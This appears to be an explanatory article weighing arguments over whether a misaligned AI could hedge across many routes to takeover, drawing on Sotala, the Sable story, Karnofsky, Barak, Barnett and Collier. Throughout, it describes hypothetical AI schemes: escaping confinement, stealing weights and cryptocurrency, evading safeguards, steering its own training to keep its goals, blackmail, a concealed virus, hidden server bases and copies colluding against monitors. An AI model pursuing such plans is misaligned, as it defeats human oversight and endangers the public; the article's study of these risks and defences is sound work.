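# Could a misaligned AI hedge across many parallel routes to power?

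## What it means for an AI to have many routes to power

An AI takeover is a scenario in which an AI system or group of systems gains control that humans can no longer reverse. Researchers who study the risk disagree about how this could happen, including whether an AI that sought power would have to rely on one plan or could pursue several and continue if some failed.

A misaligned AI is one whose goals conflict with what its makers and the public want. "Goals" here means the outcomes that the system's behaviour steers towards, whether or not it has anything like desires. Misalignment alone does not produce a takeover, because a weak system with bad goals can do little. In *Rozłączne scenariusze katastrofalnego ryzyka SI* (2024), the Polish translation of a 2018 book chapter, Kaj Sotala splits the usual argument for AI risk into a claim about values, that an AI might act on goals at odds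 with human ones, and a claim about capability, that it might become able to do serious damage. The number of routes to power an AI has is relevant to the claim about capability.

Enough power is usually called a decisive strategic advantage. The philosopher Nick Bostrom defined it in 2014 as a lead in technology and other resources large enough for "complete world domination". Barrett and Baum, in *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe* (2016), quote that definition and treat gaining the advantage and using it as separate steps, so an AI could hold it and do no harm. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) also applies the term to states, and says a superpower has a decisive strategic advantage once it can neutralise any adversary quickly and with little loss to itself. Nobody knows what it would take to get one. The research agenda *AI Governance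 to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists among its open questions whether a national AI project could gain such an advantage through persuasion and propaganda alone, and whether cyberattacks would be enough.

Takeover is narrower than "loss of control", the term official documents prefer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines loss of control as AI systems operating outside anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining it. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) argues that people could lose control without any AI gaining it, if AI disrupted human affairs badly enough.

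Some people argue that a misaligned AI trying to gain control could seek money, followers, political influence and access to computer systems all at once. Each of these is a route to power, and hedging means pursuing several so that the project can survive the failure of one. They say hedging would give the AI a better chance of takeover than its best single plan would, and would let it try again after a setback. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares tell a story about such an AI, called Sable, in a 2025 book. Critics reply that every extra effort can expose the whole project, that people who catch one copy of a system will look for the others, and that a failed attempt makes the next one harder.

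### Many ways to disaster, or many plans

Writers often support the hedging claim by calling AI risk "disjunctive". An outcome is disjunctive when any one of several things would cause it, and conjunctive when it requires all of them.

Suppose that ten events could each cause a disaster, that each has a 10% chance of happening, and that they are independent, so one happening doesn't change the chance of the others. The chance that none of them happens is 0.9 to the tenth power, or about 35%. That leaves a 65% chance of at least one, even though each is unlikely. If a disaster instead needs ten independent steps, each with a 90% chance of succeeding, the chance that all ten succeed is also about 35%, so the disaster is improbable even though each step is likely.

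The Effective Altruism Forum's entry *Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models* points out that most real cases are mixtures. For example, a disaster might follow if A and B both hold, or if C holds by itself. Takeover would probably be a mixture too, because every step in a route must succeed, but the AI needs only one route. If it has three separate ten-step routes, each with about a 35% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 72%. This assumes that the routes have no steps in common. If all three depend on the AI staying unnoticed, detection can block them all, and 72% is too high.

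The same entry cites Soares's model as its example of a disjunctive one and Joseph Carlsmith's as its example of a conjunctive one. Carlsmith, a philosopher, breaks the risk into six conditions that must all be true. Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley, set out his model in 2022. He put the chance of ruin from advanced AI within our lifetimes above 90%, and supported the figure with a list of things that must all go right, so that a single failure would be enough for ruin. There must be a way to keep the world safe using an AI that humans can align, and a leading organisation must know of it and have time to carry it out. Governments must not respond in ways that prevent this. Researchers must spot every lethal problem early enough to solve it. Inside the organisation, managers must tell real solutions from fake ones under pressure, and staff must not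 leak the technology.

Nearly every item on that list is something people have to do. A manager who mistakes a fake solution for a real one makes disaster possible without any AI having planned it. So Soares's 2022 argument is evidence about how many things humanity could get wrong rather than evidence that an AI would run several plans, although Soares went on to argue for that too.

Soares also conceded that his items are correlated, meaning that they tend to go well or badly together. A society competent enough to solve one would probably solve others, so the chance of survival is higher than the product of the separate chances. He took little comfort from this because he thought general competence was low, and he pointed to the American government's handling of COVID-19 tests and protective equipment. One reader objected that the model left out the premise that an early rogue AI would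 defeat humanity. The objection is fair, and the question of routes belongs under that premise.

MIRI's *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* (2023) argues that an AI with human-level ability in science and engineering could quickly outperform people through any one of many advantages, such as speed or mathematical skill. But an AI with many advantages may still pursue only one plan, just as a chess program can be better than its opponent in several respects and still play one move at a time.

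There can be several routes to AI takeover even if no single AI has more than one plan. For example, three companies might each build a misaligned AI. The first would embezzle money and buy influence. The second would copy itself onto outside computers. The third would do neither, but a government might hand it control of essential services. If each case has an independent 10% chance of ending in takeover, the chance of at least one takeover is 27%. But if a bank's auditors catch the first AI embezzling, it has nothing to fall back on, because the other two routes belong to separate AIs.

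Conversely, an AI can have many plans but, in effect, only one way to succeed. For example, it might run three schemes that all depend on the same stolen password.

### Sotala's scenarios

Sotala's work is a bridge between the two claims, because some of his ways to disaster are things a single AI could combine and others are not. He began with a series of blog posts in April 2016, in answer to critics who said that the argument for AI risk relied on a long chain of events. In the first post of *Disjunctive AI risk scenarios* he described four ways in which AIs could gain a decisive advantage:

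- In a hardware overhang, computers improve faster than software, so the first good algorithm for general intelligence can run as thousands or millions of copies at once.
- In a speed explosion, machines design faster machines, and each generation arrives sooner than the last.
- In an intelligence explosion, an AI designs a smarter AI, which designs a smarter one still.
- In a gradual shift, people hand over more and more work until AI systems control large parts of society.

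A second post, also titled *Disjunctive AI risk scenarios* (2016), dealt with how an AI comes to act freely. It might escape by persuading someone or by finding a technical weakness. Its owners might release it because competitors were doing the same, they thought confinement was wrong, or they trusted it. A person near death, or a country losing a war, might release it in desperation. Or it might stay confined while people got into the habit of doing whatever it advised. As evidence that firms will take such risks for profit, Sotala noted that financial companies trusted trading software with huge sums even though a software fault had cost one of them, Knight Capital, $440 million in 2012. Human release remains a concern, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) includes deliberate decisions to release highly autonomous systems among the ways control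 could be lost.

In *Some conceptual highlights from "Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk"*, his 2018 summary of the book chapter, Sotala argues that an AI need not be superhuman at everything. It needs only the abilities that matter for doing damage, and he names social manipulation, cyberwarfare and biological warfare. He also introduces a lower threshold than Bostrom's, the major strategic advantage, which is enough power "to pose a catastrophic risk to human society", with catastrophe meaning at least ten million deaths. He added it because Bostrom's term leaves out some terrible outcomes, such as an AI destroying most of humanity and itself without ever dominating the world.

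The table sorts Sotala's scenarios by who has to act. He describes how the scenarios in the first, second and fifth rows can contribute to others, but the remaining entries are inferences from who makes the decision.

| Scenario | Who acts | Could one AI combine it with others? |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware overhang, speed explosion, intelligence explosion | The AI, perhaps with its developers' help | Yes: each can contribute to the other two |
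| Manipulation, cyberwarfare, biological warfare | The AI | Yes: skill in one can help it gain the others |
| Escape from confinement | The AI | Yes: escape could open the way to the rest |
| Release for profit, on principle, from misplaced trust or in desperation | People | In part: an AI could press for release, but people decide |
| Gradual handover of work and decisions | Many firms and governments | In part: an AI could build on power it had received |
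| Several AIs with conflicting goals | Each AI for itself | No: they are rivals |

The second row comes closest to hedging. Sotala gives the example of an AI that is good at manipulation and uses it to find human collaborators with other skills, or one that breaks into computers and finds material for blackmail. In both cases one route helps with another, which makes the routes more productive but also less independent. Sotala stresses the AI's ability to adapt, and does not argue that it would keep spare plans running as insurance. He writes that an AI could not work out a master plan for conquest at the start but could respond to events faster than its human opponents, much as an expert player beats a novice without having calculated the whole game from the first move.

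The last row depends on what counts as one AI. Sotala treats many copies with the same goals as a single AI, which is sensible here because the copies could share a plan. He also describes a scenario called "the wars of the desperate AIs", in which many weak systems with different goals attack humanity despite poor odds, because each expects some other system to win if it waits. None of these systems is hedging, even though humanity faces many attempts. Sotala's remark that defenders have to succeed every time while an attacker needs to succeed only once applies to the systems as a group, and it does not mean that any single AI gets many tries. Carlsmith later distinguished advantages that one AI holds alone from those that several AIs hold only if they coordinate or happen to seek power at about the same time.

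Sotala's chapter also contains a simple rule, which he takes from Carl Shulman, for when a rational AI would turn on humans. It would do so if

P × U(success) + (1 − P) × U(failure) > U(cooperation),

where P is its chance of success and each U is the value of an outcome by the AI's own lights. Suppose success is worth 100, continued cooperation is worth 20, and failure is worth nothing because humans shut the system down. The AI then gains by attacking once P exceeds 20%. If other routes would survive the failure, and are worth 10 to it, the threshold drops to about 11%. Spare routes could therefore make an AI bolder as well as more likely to win. All of this assumes that the failed attack leaves the spare routes intact, which critics of the hedging claim doubt.

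### Four questions that divide the positions

Hedging across many routes to power depends first on whether the routes are open and separate. A route is open if an AI could make progress along it, for instance by earning money without a human to hold the bank account. Two routes are separate if one can fail without the other failing. Routes that rely on the same computers, accomplices or forged identity are correlated, so ten of them may give the AI little better chance of success than one.

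Even if the routes are separate, adding more may not help the AI. Each new route adds a chance of success but also a chance of exposure, meaning discovery by people or systems able to act against the AI. Whether another route helps depends on which chance grows faster, and the answer could differ between the second route and the twentieth.

When one of an AI's routes to power is discovered, the damage to its plans depends on whether the other routes end too. Let c be the probability that they all do. If c is zero, investigators who uncover a fraud stop only that fraud, whereas if c is one, the first discovery ends every route. Much of the disagreement between those who fear a hedging AI and those who think it would soon be caught is about the value of c.

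The last dispute is over what happens after a failure. A failed or partial attempt may serve as a warning shot that leads people to tighten their defences. It may also leave the AI, or a copy of it, free to try again with a better idea of what went wrong. Some writers think neither matters much, because they expect the outcome to be decided at the first critical try, which is the first occasion on which an AI could take over if it chose to. Safety would then depend on the AI's motives, and an AI that was certain to win would not need a second plan.

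## The case that an AI could spread its bets and try again

The best-known case for a hedging AI is a fictional story in Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). One of the book's three parts follows Sable, an AI that escapes from the company that built it and eventually kills everyone. Yudkowsky and Soares do not offer the story as a forecast, and in *Why did you have Sable’s expansion phase go that way?*, part of the book's online supplement, they describe the scenario as especially slow and comprehensible. They explain there that they kept trying to convey how many options an escaped AI would have.

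### The Sable story

Sable belongs to a fictional company named Galvanic. It has a long-term memory, reasons in strings of numbers rather than in English, and performs better the more machines it runs on. Galvanic has it work on a batch of hard math problems for sixteen hours, using 200,000 graphics processors, the chips that run most AI. The video channel AI in Context retold the story. Its comparison of the two versions, *Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, quotes the book's estimate that a person would need about fourteen thousand years to think as many thoughts as Sable does in those sixteen hours.

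During those sixteen hours, Sable's reasoning gradually shifts to concepts that Galvanic's safeguards do not detect, and it starts to plan its escape. Because it knows that Galvanic will train it further on its answers, it arranges its thoughts so that the training will strengthen the ones it wants to keep. It solves a few of the problems. It could also prove the Riemann hypothesis, which was still unproved when the book came out, but it doesn't because a proof would attract too much attention.

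Galvanic then releases a version of Sable to customers. As the blogger Scott Alexander summarises the story in his *Book Review* (2025), the copies that Galvanic watches least closely contact one another. Some steal Sable's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. Others steal cryptocurrency and rent computers on which a large copy can run unobserved, and that copy coordinates the rest. It gathers money and computing power and recruits people, some of whom believe Sable is their boyfriend, and uses them all to set up robot factories and biology laboratories. It also sabotages rival companies and gets back into Galvanic to make sure the company's next models are Sables too.

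Sable still needs people to keep the data centres running, so it does not try to kill everyone straight away. It releases a virus that seems like a light cold and causes cancer a month later. People give Sable huge amounts of computing power to look for cures, and put AI to work across the economy to make up for lost labour. Eventually Sable has the resources to make itself far more intelligent without losing its goals, and it no longer needs people.

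At many points in the story, the authors put an obstacle in Sable's way, list several things it tries, and don't say which one succeeds. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI and agrees with most of the book, paraphrases this in his *Book Review* (2025) as "one of them works, it doesn't matter which one". He sees it as a precaution against readers who would dismiss the whole danger because they found one detail silly. He adds that the authors often make things harder for Sable than necessary by assuming that promising methods fail.

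The formula also makes sense as a claim about probability. If Sable has five independent ways past an obstacle, each with a 30% chance of working, the chance that at least one works is 83%.

But Sable has to get past a series of obstacles. If there are six, and it has five ways past each, each with a 30% chance of working, its chance of getting past all six is only about 33%. With ten ways past each obstacle, that rises to 84%. With five ways that each have a 10% chance, it falls to about 0.5%. So the formula supports a confident prediction that Sable will succeed only if it has a great many options or fairly good ones.

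### A predictable winner with unpredictable moves

Yudkowsky and Soares think a superintelligence, meaning an AI much more capable than any human, would have good enough options, and they use chess to explain why. In *Isn't it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?* they imagine playing against the program Stockfish 17. They could easily predict that it would win, but not which moves it would make, because predicting those would require playing at least as well as it does.

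This may look inconsistent, since the result of a game follows from its moves. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that the rules of chess have far more consequences than any player can work out, and that the stronger player knows more of them. If a much stronger player's move looks odd, a weaker player should suspect that they have misjudged the position. By the same reasoning, someone could be confident that a superintelligence would get past an obstacle and still be unable to name the plan it would use. If so, nobody could meet a demand for the plan in advance, even if the outcome were certain.

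MIRI's *The Problem* also uses the chess program Stockfish as an example of persistence. If an opponent blocks its plan, Stockfish immediately finds another and keeps playing to win. MIRI expects AI that is smarter than humans to behave this way too, because finishing a long project in a surprising world requires adapting to setbacks. This supports the idea that a misaligned AI would try again more than the idea that it would run several plans at once, since an AI that always finds a new plan when the old one fails may need only one at a time.

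*AI can win a conflict against us*, an article on the website AISafety.info, lists ways in which a superintelligent AI could gain power, including making money in financial markets, persuading or paying people, breaking into computers, copying itself and inventing weapons. It adds that the AI could chain these together and carry out many at the same time. The article limits the chess argument to cases where there is a large and complex space of strategies to search, since nobody, however clever, can beat a careful child at noughts and crosses. According to the article, the real world is easily complex enough.

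The comparison also assumes that the two sides start with similar forces. *To what extent can humans forecast the impacts of superintelligent AGI?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, considers a chess match in which they don't. It puts the chess program AlphaZero at about 3,500 on the Elo scale, which rates players by their results, and a grandmaster at about 2,500. A pawn is worth roughly 200 points, so removing AlphaZero's queen should cut its effective strength to about 1,500. Under the Elo formula, a player rated 1,000 points lower can expect about 0.3% of the available game points, so the grandmaster should win almost every game. The estimate extrapolates from the value of a single pawn, and a program trained to play with fewer pieces would probably do better. Still, an AI that begins with no money, legal standing or body of its own also starts at a disadvantage. Much of the Sable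 story is about how an AI might acquire these things before anyone realised it was competing with humans.

### Karnofsky's argument from numbers

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, makes a case that does not depend on superintelligence. In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022), he supposes that AI systems can do roughly what a skilled person can do at a computer, and that they coordinate to overthrow humanity. He asks whether they could win, and leaves why they would try to other essays.

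Karnofsky starts his answer by comparing the computing power needed to train an AI with the computing power needed to run it. He adapts estimates from a report by Ajeya Cotra and assumes that human-level AI arrives around 2036. On these estimates, training the AI takes 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, and running one copy takes 10¹⁴ operations per second. The computing power used for training could therefore run one copy for 10¹⁶ seconds, or about 300 million years, or run several hundred million copies for a year each. That is more than 1,000 times the staff of Google, more than 100 times the personnel of the US armed forces, and 5–10% of the world's working-age population. The copies could then earn money to rent more computers, and look for ways to run more copies on each one.

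Such figures depend heavily on how much computing each copy needs. Yudkowsky and Soares guess, on another page of their supplement (*Wouldn't AI need to grow into a whole civilization before it could be dangerous?*), that about 200,000 copies of OpenAI's GPT-5 were running at any time in August 2025. Karnofsky's figure of 300 million is about 1,500 times larger. Yudkowsky and Soares put little weight on the comparison with a human population, because they doubt that one copy of an AI will ever be much like one person.

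A large population of AIs has an obvious weakness, which is that people can switch off the servers. Karnofsky therefore thinks that the AIs would need what he calls an "AI headquarters", meaning property where they could run computers and build equipment without interference. He describes several ways to get one:

- They could win over human allies by deception, threats or sincere promises of good treatment later, and have the allies rent servers and buy property in their own names.
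- They could find security holes in the company that runs them and fake the signs of ordinary work, while using its servers for their own purposes.
- If they already operated drones and other military equipment, they could defend a piece of territory or make a deal with a government.

He expects them to "mix-and-match" these methods. For example, they might fake their work for long enough to recruit some important people, then threaten others until they controlled military forces. They could also set up several headquarters, so that losing one would not defeat them. He thinks restricting AI to a few copies would not remove the danger, because a single escaped system could break into some servers, recruit a few people and start earning money. To an outsider, this might look like a group of traders renting computers.

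Karnofsky's AIs spread their bets, but they do not try again and again. He compares them to the population of a country before a revolution, which mostly avoids isolated and hopeless attacks until it has a real chance of winning. In the meantime, people occasionally catch an AI stealing or lying, perhaps because of a bug, but the world keeps using AI. These incidents are accidents that do not stop the AIs' project, and he does not suggest that the AIs use them to practise.

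### Why several routes might serve an AI better than one

None of these writers sets out the argument for hedging step by step, but their work contains the parts of one.

The case begins with how easily an AI can be copied. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that anyone with enough computers can copy a trained AI at minimal expense, and that an AI population could grow in minutes as much as a human population grows in hundreds of years. If a gang of ten people sends five to raise money, only five remain to break into a building, but an AI that could add copies this easily would lose little on one route by starting another.

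This assumes that the AI can get the extra computers and that the copies will work together. Mowshowitz calls cooperation among the copies the most important "hard step" in the Sable story. Sable's design also limits it. Because it thinks better on more machines, using processors to steal cryptocurrency leaves fewer for planning, unless it can rent more. Copying an AI also does not copy everything it needs, so a thousand new copies might all have to send their messages to the same laboratory technician.

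Defenders would also have to guard many routes at once. Mowshowitz takes up the book's comparison with computer security, where an attacker with enough time and resources will find the one case in billions that the defence does not cover. Banks look for fraud, cloud companies look for stolen accounts, and laboratories check who is ordering dangerous materials. An AI trying all these routes could shift its effort to the one with the weakest defences.

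Attacking many fronts helps the AI only if the weakest one is worth winning. An AI might steal a badly protected company's money, but that money would not give it control of an army. Watching many fronts could also become inexpensive, because defenders could run many copies of an AI too. Jakub Kraus (2025), in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, suggests that fast, inexpensive language models could continuously read an AI's memories, outputs, emails and social media posts for signs of malice.

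An AI might lose very little from a failed attempt if people mistook the attempt for something else. Kraus notes that in the Sable story, intelligence agencies detect the AI's cyberattacks but blame human hackers. In real life, a theft of cryptocurrency would look like the work of a human thief, and a model that opened files it had no permission to read might look like faulty software. The victim would close one security hole, but the AI would learn how the defence worked and could use that knowledge elsewhere.

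This works only if investigators keep getting the cause wrong and the lesson reaches the copies that survive. Kraus finds the first condition implausible in a world that knows it has AI as capable as Sable. Sable can easily meet the second because it has a long-term memory and its processors act like brains "sharing memories and what they learn". An AI without those abilities would have to leave notes for its other copies, and investigators might find the notes. Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that people would respond adequately even to an attempt they correctly understood, but that is a claim about people's reactions and needs separate evidence.

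Finally, success on one route can help with another. An AI with money could pay people to do things it cannot do itself. AISafety.info gives the example of Satoshi Nakamoto, the unidentified inventor of Bitcoin, who made billions in a way that did not require being human. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that, to act in the physical world, an AI could use existing industry instead of building its own from nothing. It could take control of industrial machines, use robots to build better robot factories, and use DNA synthesis laboratories to develop its own biotechnology.

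Suppose an AI has a 20% chance of finding a capable accomplice if it has no money and a 60% chance if it has plenty. Suppose too that it has a 40% chance of getting plenty. If it pursues both, its chance of finding the accomplice rises from 20% to 36%. If a bank freezes the account before the AI can spend the money, the chance falls back to 20%, and later routes that rely on the accomplice would also be less likely to work.

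### Does a list of plans show that any would work?

Some critics of the book object that naming many plans is not evidence for any of them. In *IABIED Misc Discussion Thread* on the forum LessWrong, a reader who already accepted the book's conclusion imagines telling a sceptic that the AI builds androids in a barn in North Dakota, and the sceptic replying "that's not an argument that it could or would". The reader also thought Sable's communications would be too easy to trace, since somebody would notice many copies of a business program contacting a server that did not belong to the vendor. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* makes the broader complaint that Yudkowsky and Soares rely on vague theory, parables and the Sable story where readers would expect evidence.

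The objection is correct but limited. A long list is impressive only to someone who already thinks its items are reasonably likely to work.

Kraus applies the objection to the particular obstacles Sable gets past. He calls its success "far from guaranteed" and observes that each obstacle is also an opportunity to stop a real AI. Companies could protect their weights better, laboratories could tighten their security, and researchers could take it seriously when a model began to reason in a language they did not understand. He also doubts that a superintelligence would face only humans, because by then there could be billions of highly capable AI agents, some of which might oppose a takeover. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that people would not know how to keep those agents on humanity's side, and that the agents might cooperate with one another instead.

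Alexander worries about AI but dislikes the story for a different reason. He thinks it assumes without justification that Sable can improve by running on more machines, and that it depends on this assumption to have one AI go suddenly from safe to dangerous. He prefers the approach of *AI 2027*, a scenario he helped write, in which a misaligned AI gradually gets control of the economy because people find it profitable to hand over control. An AI in that position would have much less need for stolen cryptocurrency and secret laboratories.

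Mowshowitz replies that Deep Think, a Google DeepMind system that came out after the story was written, already shows signs of the technique that Alexander doubts. AI in Context left the technique out of its own version of the story, which has many separate copies of an AI closer to current language models. It concluded that a dangerous scenario may not need a major breakthrough. These replies make Sable's abilities more believable, but they do not show that a single AI would get far ahead of all the others, the part Alexander found hardest to accept.

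Yudkowsky and Soares would say that they wrote the story to make the range of options vivid, and that the list was not meant to prove that a particular plan would work. Their confidence comes from the difference in ability between humanity and a superintelligence. Kraus quotes their comparison of humanity to a cavalry regiment from 1825 facing a modern army. The regiment's officers would have been no safer for being unable to list the weapons that were about to defeat them. Mowshowitz goes further and argues that a superintelligence would still get what it wanted even if you ruled out every new invention.

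This is a good answer if the AI outmatches people by as much as Stockfish outmatches an amateur. It is much weaker if the AI is only slightly more capable than the people trying to stop it, since nobody can confidently predict the winner of a match between near equals. In that case, the argument needs separate evidence for each route. Karnofsky's numbers support the argument only if the copies cooperate and find somewhere safe to run.

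Having many plans does not help if they all depend on the same conditions. Besides cooperation among the copies, Mowshowitz identifies two more conditions in the Sable story that a critic could attack: Sable gains a substantial lead over other AI systems, and nobody works out what is happening in a way that leads to a coordinated response. If the copies stopped cooperating, or a rival AI kept up, five ways of raising money would not save the project. Mowshowitz himself doubts that discovery would make much difference. He expects that plenty of people would suspect something was badly wrong and that Sable would win anyway. He cites the book's example of leaded petrol, which people went on using for decades because the warning signs were clear but fell short of proof. But the companies that sold leaded petrol had a financial reason to dispute the evidence, while a bank that discovered an AI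 stealing from it would have every reason to act.

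## The case that many plans are easier to stop than one

Optimists see the same routes as many chances for people to catch the AI, and they make four separate arguments. First, every extra plan leaves more traces, and one trace may be enough to start an investigation. Second, copies of one system share its habits and blind spots, so they tend to fail together. Third, people build better defences after a failed attempt. Fourth, each plan is itself a chain of steps that must all succeed. Several of the people who make these arguments worry about AI themselves, and none of them sets out all four.

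### One trace may be enough

Sotala wrote that defenders have to succeed every time, while an attacker has to succeed only once. Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard and OpenAI, argues in *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025) that good detection reverses this. He recalls his former colleague Butler Lampson saying that burglars stay away from a house because of its alarm rather than its lock. An AI model's refusals are like a lock, because someone can rephrase a harmful request until one version gets through. But if the company also watches for suspicious requests and investigates them, that person has to escape notice every time. If each request has a 1% chance of raising an alarm, a plan that needs 300 requests has about a 5% chance of raising none.

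Barak was writing mainly about people who misuse AI. In a comment on the LessWrong copy of *Six Thoughts on AI Safety*, he extended the point to a world in which some AIs are aligned and a small fraction are not. He also thinks the risk of detection deters misuse. In *It’s 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?*, from July 2026, he imagines a North Korean intelligence officer who is considering using an American AI model for some illicit purpose. The officer may as well try if the model can only refuse, but may decide against it if trying could expose the whole operation. A misaligned AI considering another route would face the same choice, provided it valued the routes it already had.

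Matthew Barnett (2024) points out in *Clarifying two uses of "alignment"* that a takeover plan is more likely to leak the more allies it needs.

Reviewers of the Sable story doubt that Sable could keep its secret for so long. Kraus notes that its plague lasts for years and nobody ever suspects an autonomous AI, and that hundreds of companies adopt the model without checking it. Barak finds *AI 2027* much more realistic than the Sable story because it relies less on a sudden jump in ability, and he expects people would see warning signs before such a disaster. In *More Was Possible*, her 2025 review of the book for *Asterisk* magazine, Clara Collier observes that even *AI 2027* has several competing AIs that become more power-seeking over years. That would give people many chances to catch them.

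The 5% figure assumes that each request has an independent chance of raising the alarm. If an AI finds a type of request that the monitor never flags, it can send 300 of them as safely as one. An alarm also helps only if somebody investigates it, and a monitor that wrongly flags one in a thousand harmless requests would produce a million false alarms per billion. So more plans do leave more traces, but only the traces that lead investigators to the AI responsible increase its risk of being caught.

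### Copies with the same habits

If ten copies of one AI forge documents, they may all make the same mistake, whereas ten people would probably make different ones. If they do, an auditor who learns to recognise one forgery can find the other nine. Copies may also share false beliefs. If the system wrongly believes that a cloud company deletes its records after a week, every copy that rents computers there will leave evidence behind.

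Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, come closest to this argument in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025). They point out that defenders can examine the inside of an AI system, although how much they learn depends on its design and on progress in interpreting it. Detectives cannot examine the members of a human gang this way. What defenders found in one copy of an AI would usually be true of the other copies.

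But similarity can help the AI too. In a reply to Barnett, Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, describes a company that runs several different AIs and stays in control as long as at least one reports on the others. He warns that the AIs might be so alike that they would all collude instead.

Barak is more hopeful about using AI to watch AI, because he thinks models may have only what he calls "bounded misalignment". A model with this fault may cheat at its task or misread its instructions, but it doesn't secretly work towards an unrelated goal. A copy told to monitor another would try to do so, and adding more monitors would catch more failures, whereas extra monitors would be useless if the copies shared a hidden goal. In mid-2026, Barak's impression was that misalignment in the models of the time was bounded, but he did not rule out that more capable models would scheme.

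The argument therefore depends on what the copies have in common. Copies that make the same mistakes are easier to find, but it is harder to use one against another if they share a goal. With some extra effort, an AI could also give its copies different tools and methods, or it could recruit an unrelated system for its second route.

### What people learn from a failure

Yudkowsky and Soares think alignment has to work on the first critical try, and they draw a line between the weak AIs before it and the unstoppable ones after. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu deny that the line is sharp. They compare future AIs to Microsoft, which would be hard to shut down but could not conquer the world. They argue that while AIs are in that middle range, people could see what goes wrong and correct it. The three founded Mechanize, which works on automating jobs,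 so they have a stake in the question.

Narayanan and Kapoor think the learning begins well before any attempt at takeover. They imagine a robot told to fetch paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible. If it ignores traffic laws or steals the paperclips, its makers will shut it down and redesign it. An AI has to pass many such tests before an organisation trusts it with anything important. A deceptive AI might behave well until then, but Narayanan and Kapoor regard deception as an engineering problem and expect advances in AI to make it easier to detect.

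Clara Collier argues that if AI progresses gradually, people will have more than one try. A defender of the book replied that a weaker AI's failed takeover might provide some useful information but would give people no experience with an AI strong enough to win. Collier objected in a follow-up comment that this assumes a misaligned superintelligence could take over. She thinks success also depends on how people and other AIs respond, and that a wide range of systems may outperform human experts but be unable to overthrow humanity alone.

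She also saw a dilemma in the Sable story. If Sable's abilities are radically new, the story needs a sudden jump that the book does not justify. If they are stronger versions of what earlier models could do, people should be able to apply what they learned from those models. Another defender answered with an example from the book. Companies trained their models in English to refuse requests for methamphetamine recipes, but in 2024 users were still getting round the training by asking in Portuguese. Collier replied that supervision has also worked in many cases.

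The Portuguese example shows that people can fix the failure they saw and miss a very similar one. They may also have little time to look for a deeper solution. The book suggests that if one company stopped to find one, a competitor with fewer safeguards would carry on. The optimists' argument is strongest if the early failures are visible and do little damage, as they would be if weak AIs attacked too soon. The blogger titotal has modelled the possibility of such early attacks.

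### Long chains of steps

Collier doubts several steps in Sable's plan. The biologists she spoke to were extremely sceptical that an AI could do the bioengineering in such stories without repeated physical experiments, which would take a long time to set up. There might be too little existing data, and computer simulations might be too inaccurate. She has similar doubts about prediction and persuasion, and without persuasion Sable could not recruit its human accomplices.

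Barak argues that cyberattacks are common but biological, chemical and nuclear attacks are very rare, because an attacker has to obtain materials, make the weapon and distribute it without being detected. He thinks biological weapons are the most likely exception, since many people may already be able to get the equipment. Narayanan and Kapoor describe a phishing attack, in which a criminal picks a victim, writes a convincing email, steals a password and uses it. Email filters, web browsers and trained staff can each stop the attack at a different step. Narayanan and Kapoor would rely on the same kinds of defences against a misaligned AI.

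Katja Grace, founder of AI Impacts, argues in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022) that intelligence might not be enough to get through such a chain. She says people are powerful mainly because they share knowledge and work together. The Manhattan Project employed about 100,000 people for several years, and it still needed them with John von Neumann, one of the cleverest scientists of the century, working on it. An AI somewhat smarter than one person would still be far less capable than an organisation of that size. It would also lack money, legal rights and social standing unless people gave them to it.

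The hundreds of millions of AI copies that Karnofsky describes could form an organisation of their own, which answers part of this argument. Grace accepts that AI systems might coordinate better than people do.

Takeover is less likely when a plan requires a long chain of steps, but an AI can still benefit from having several such plans. Ten independent plans that each have a 3% chance of working give it about a 26% chance of at least one success. Difficult steps are therefore a reason to hedge, unless the plans share those steps or working on one makes the others more likely to fail.

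### Barnett's argument for lawful trade

An AI with nothing to lose might accept all these risks. Barnett argues that most AIs would have a lot to lose, because they could get what they wanted by working for it.

He imagines an AI whose only goal is to have as many paperclips as possible. Someone hires it, and it spends its wages on paperclips. Both sides gain without sharing values, as a restaurant and its customers do. If AIs could own property and sell their labour, a misaligned one could grow rich legally, and a very capable one could earn more than the rest.

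Seizing power would be far riskier. People would resist, and so would other AIs, including misaligned ones whose own goals would suffer if the attacker won. War wastes resources that trade would preserve. The plan might leak before it began, and if it failed, people might shut the AI down for good. Barnett thinks any future war for world control would probably have humans and AIs on each side, rather than all AIs against all humans.

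Barak uses North Korea to show why rivals matter. If you sent the country back 200 years with its present weapons, it might rule the world, but today it is poor and isolated. He concludes that the danger from a misaligned superintelligence depends on its power relative to the systems working against it. Kraus and Collier make the same point when they complain that Sable meets no AI able to oppose it. Barak acknowledges that his comparison is reassuring only if the aligned systems together are stronger than the misaligned ones.

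In the comments on Carlsmith's *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* (2024), Barnett wrote that an AI might calculate that taking over would leave it one paperclip worse off. He does not claim that takeover would be impossible, or even difficult. In the earlier example of Shulman's rule, if lawful trade raised the value of cooperation from 20 to 60, an attack would need a 60% chance of success to be worthwhile, up from 20%. Spare routes would lower that threshold only to about 56%, whereas they nearly halved the original 20%.

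A more powerful AI would have a better chance of winning, but Barnett argues that it could also gain more from compromise. The size of that gain depends on the AI's goals. An AI that wanted to turn the whole planet into paperclips would always lose something by leaving part of it to humans. One commenter on Carlsmith's post expected misaligned AIs to put almost no value on peaceful alternatives, because their values would barely overlap with ours.

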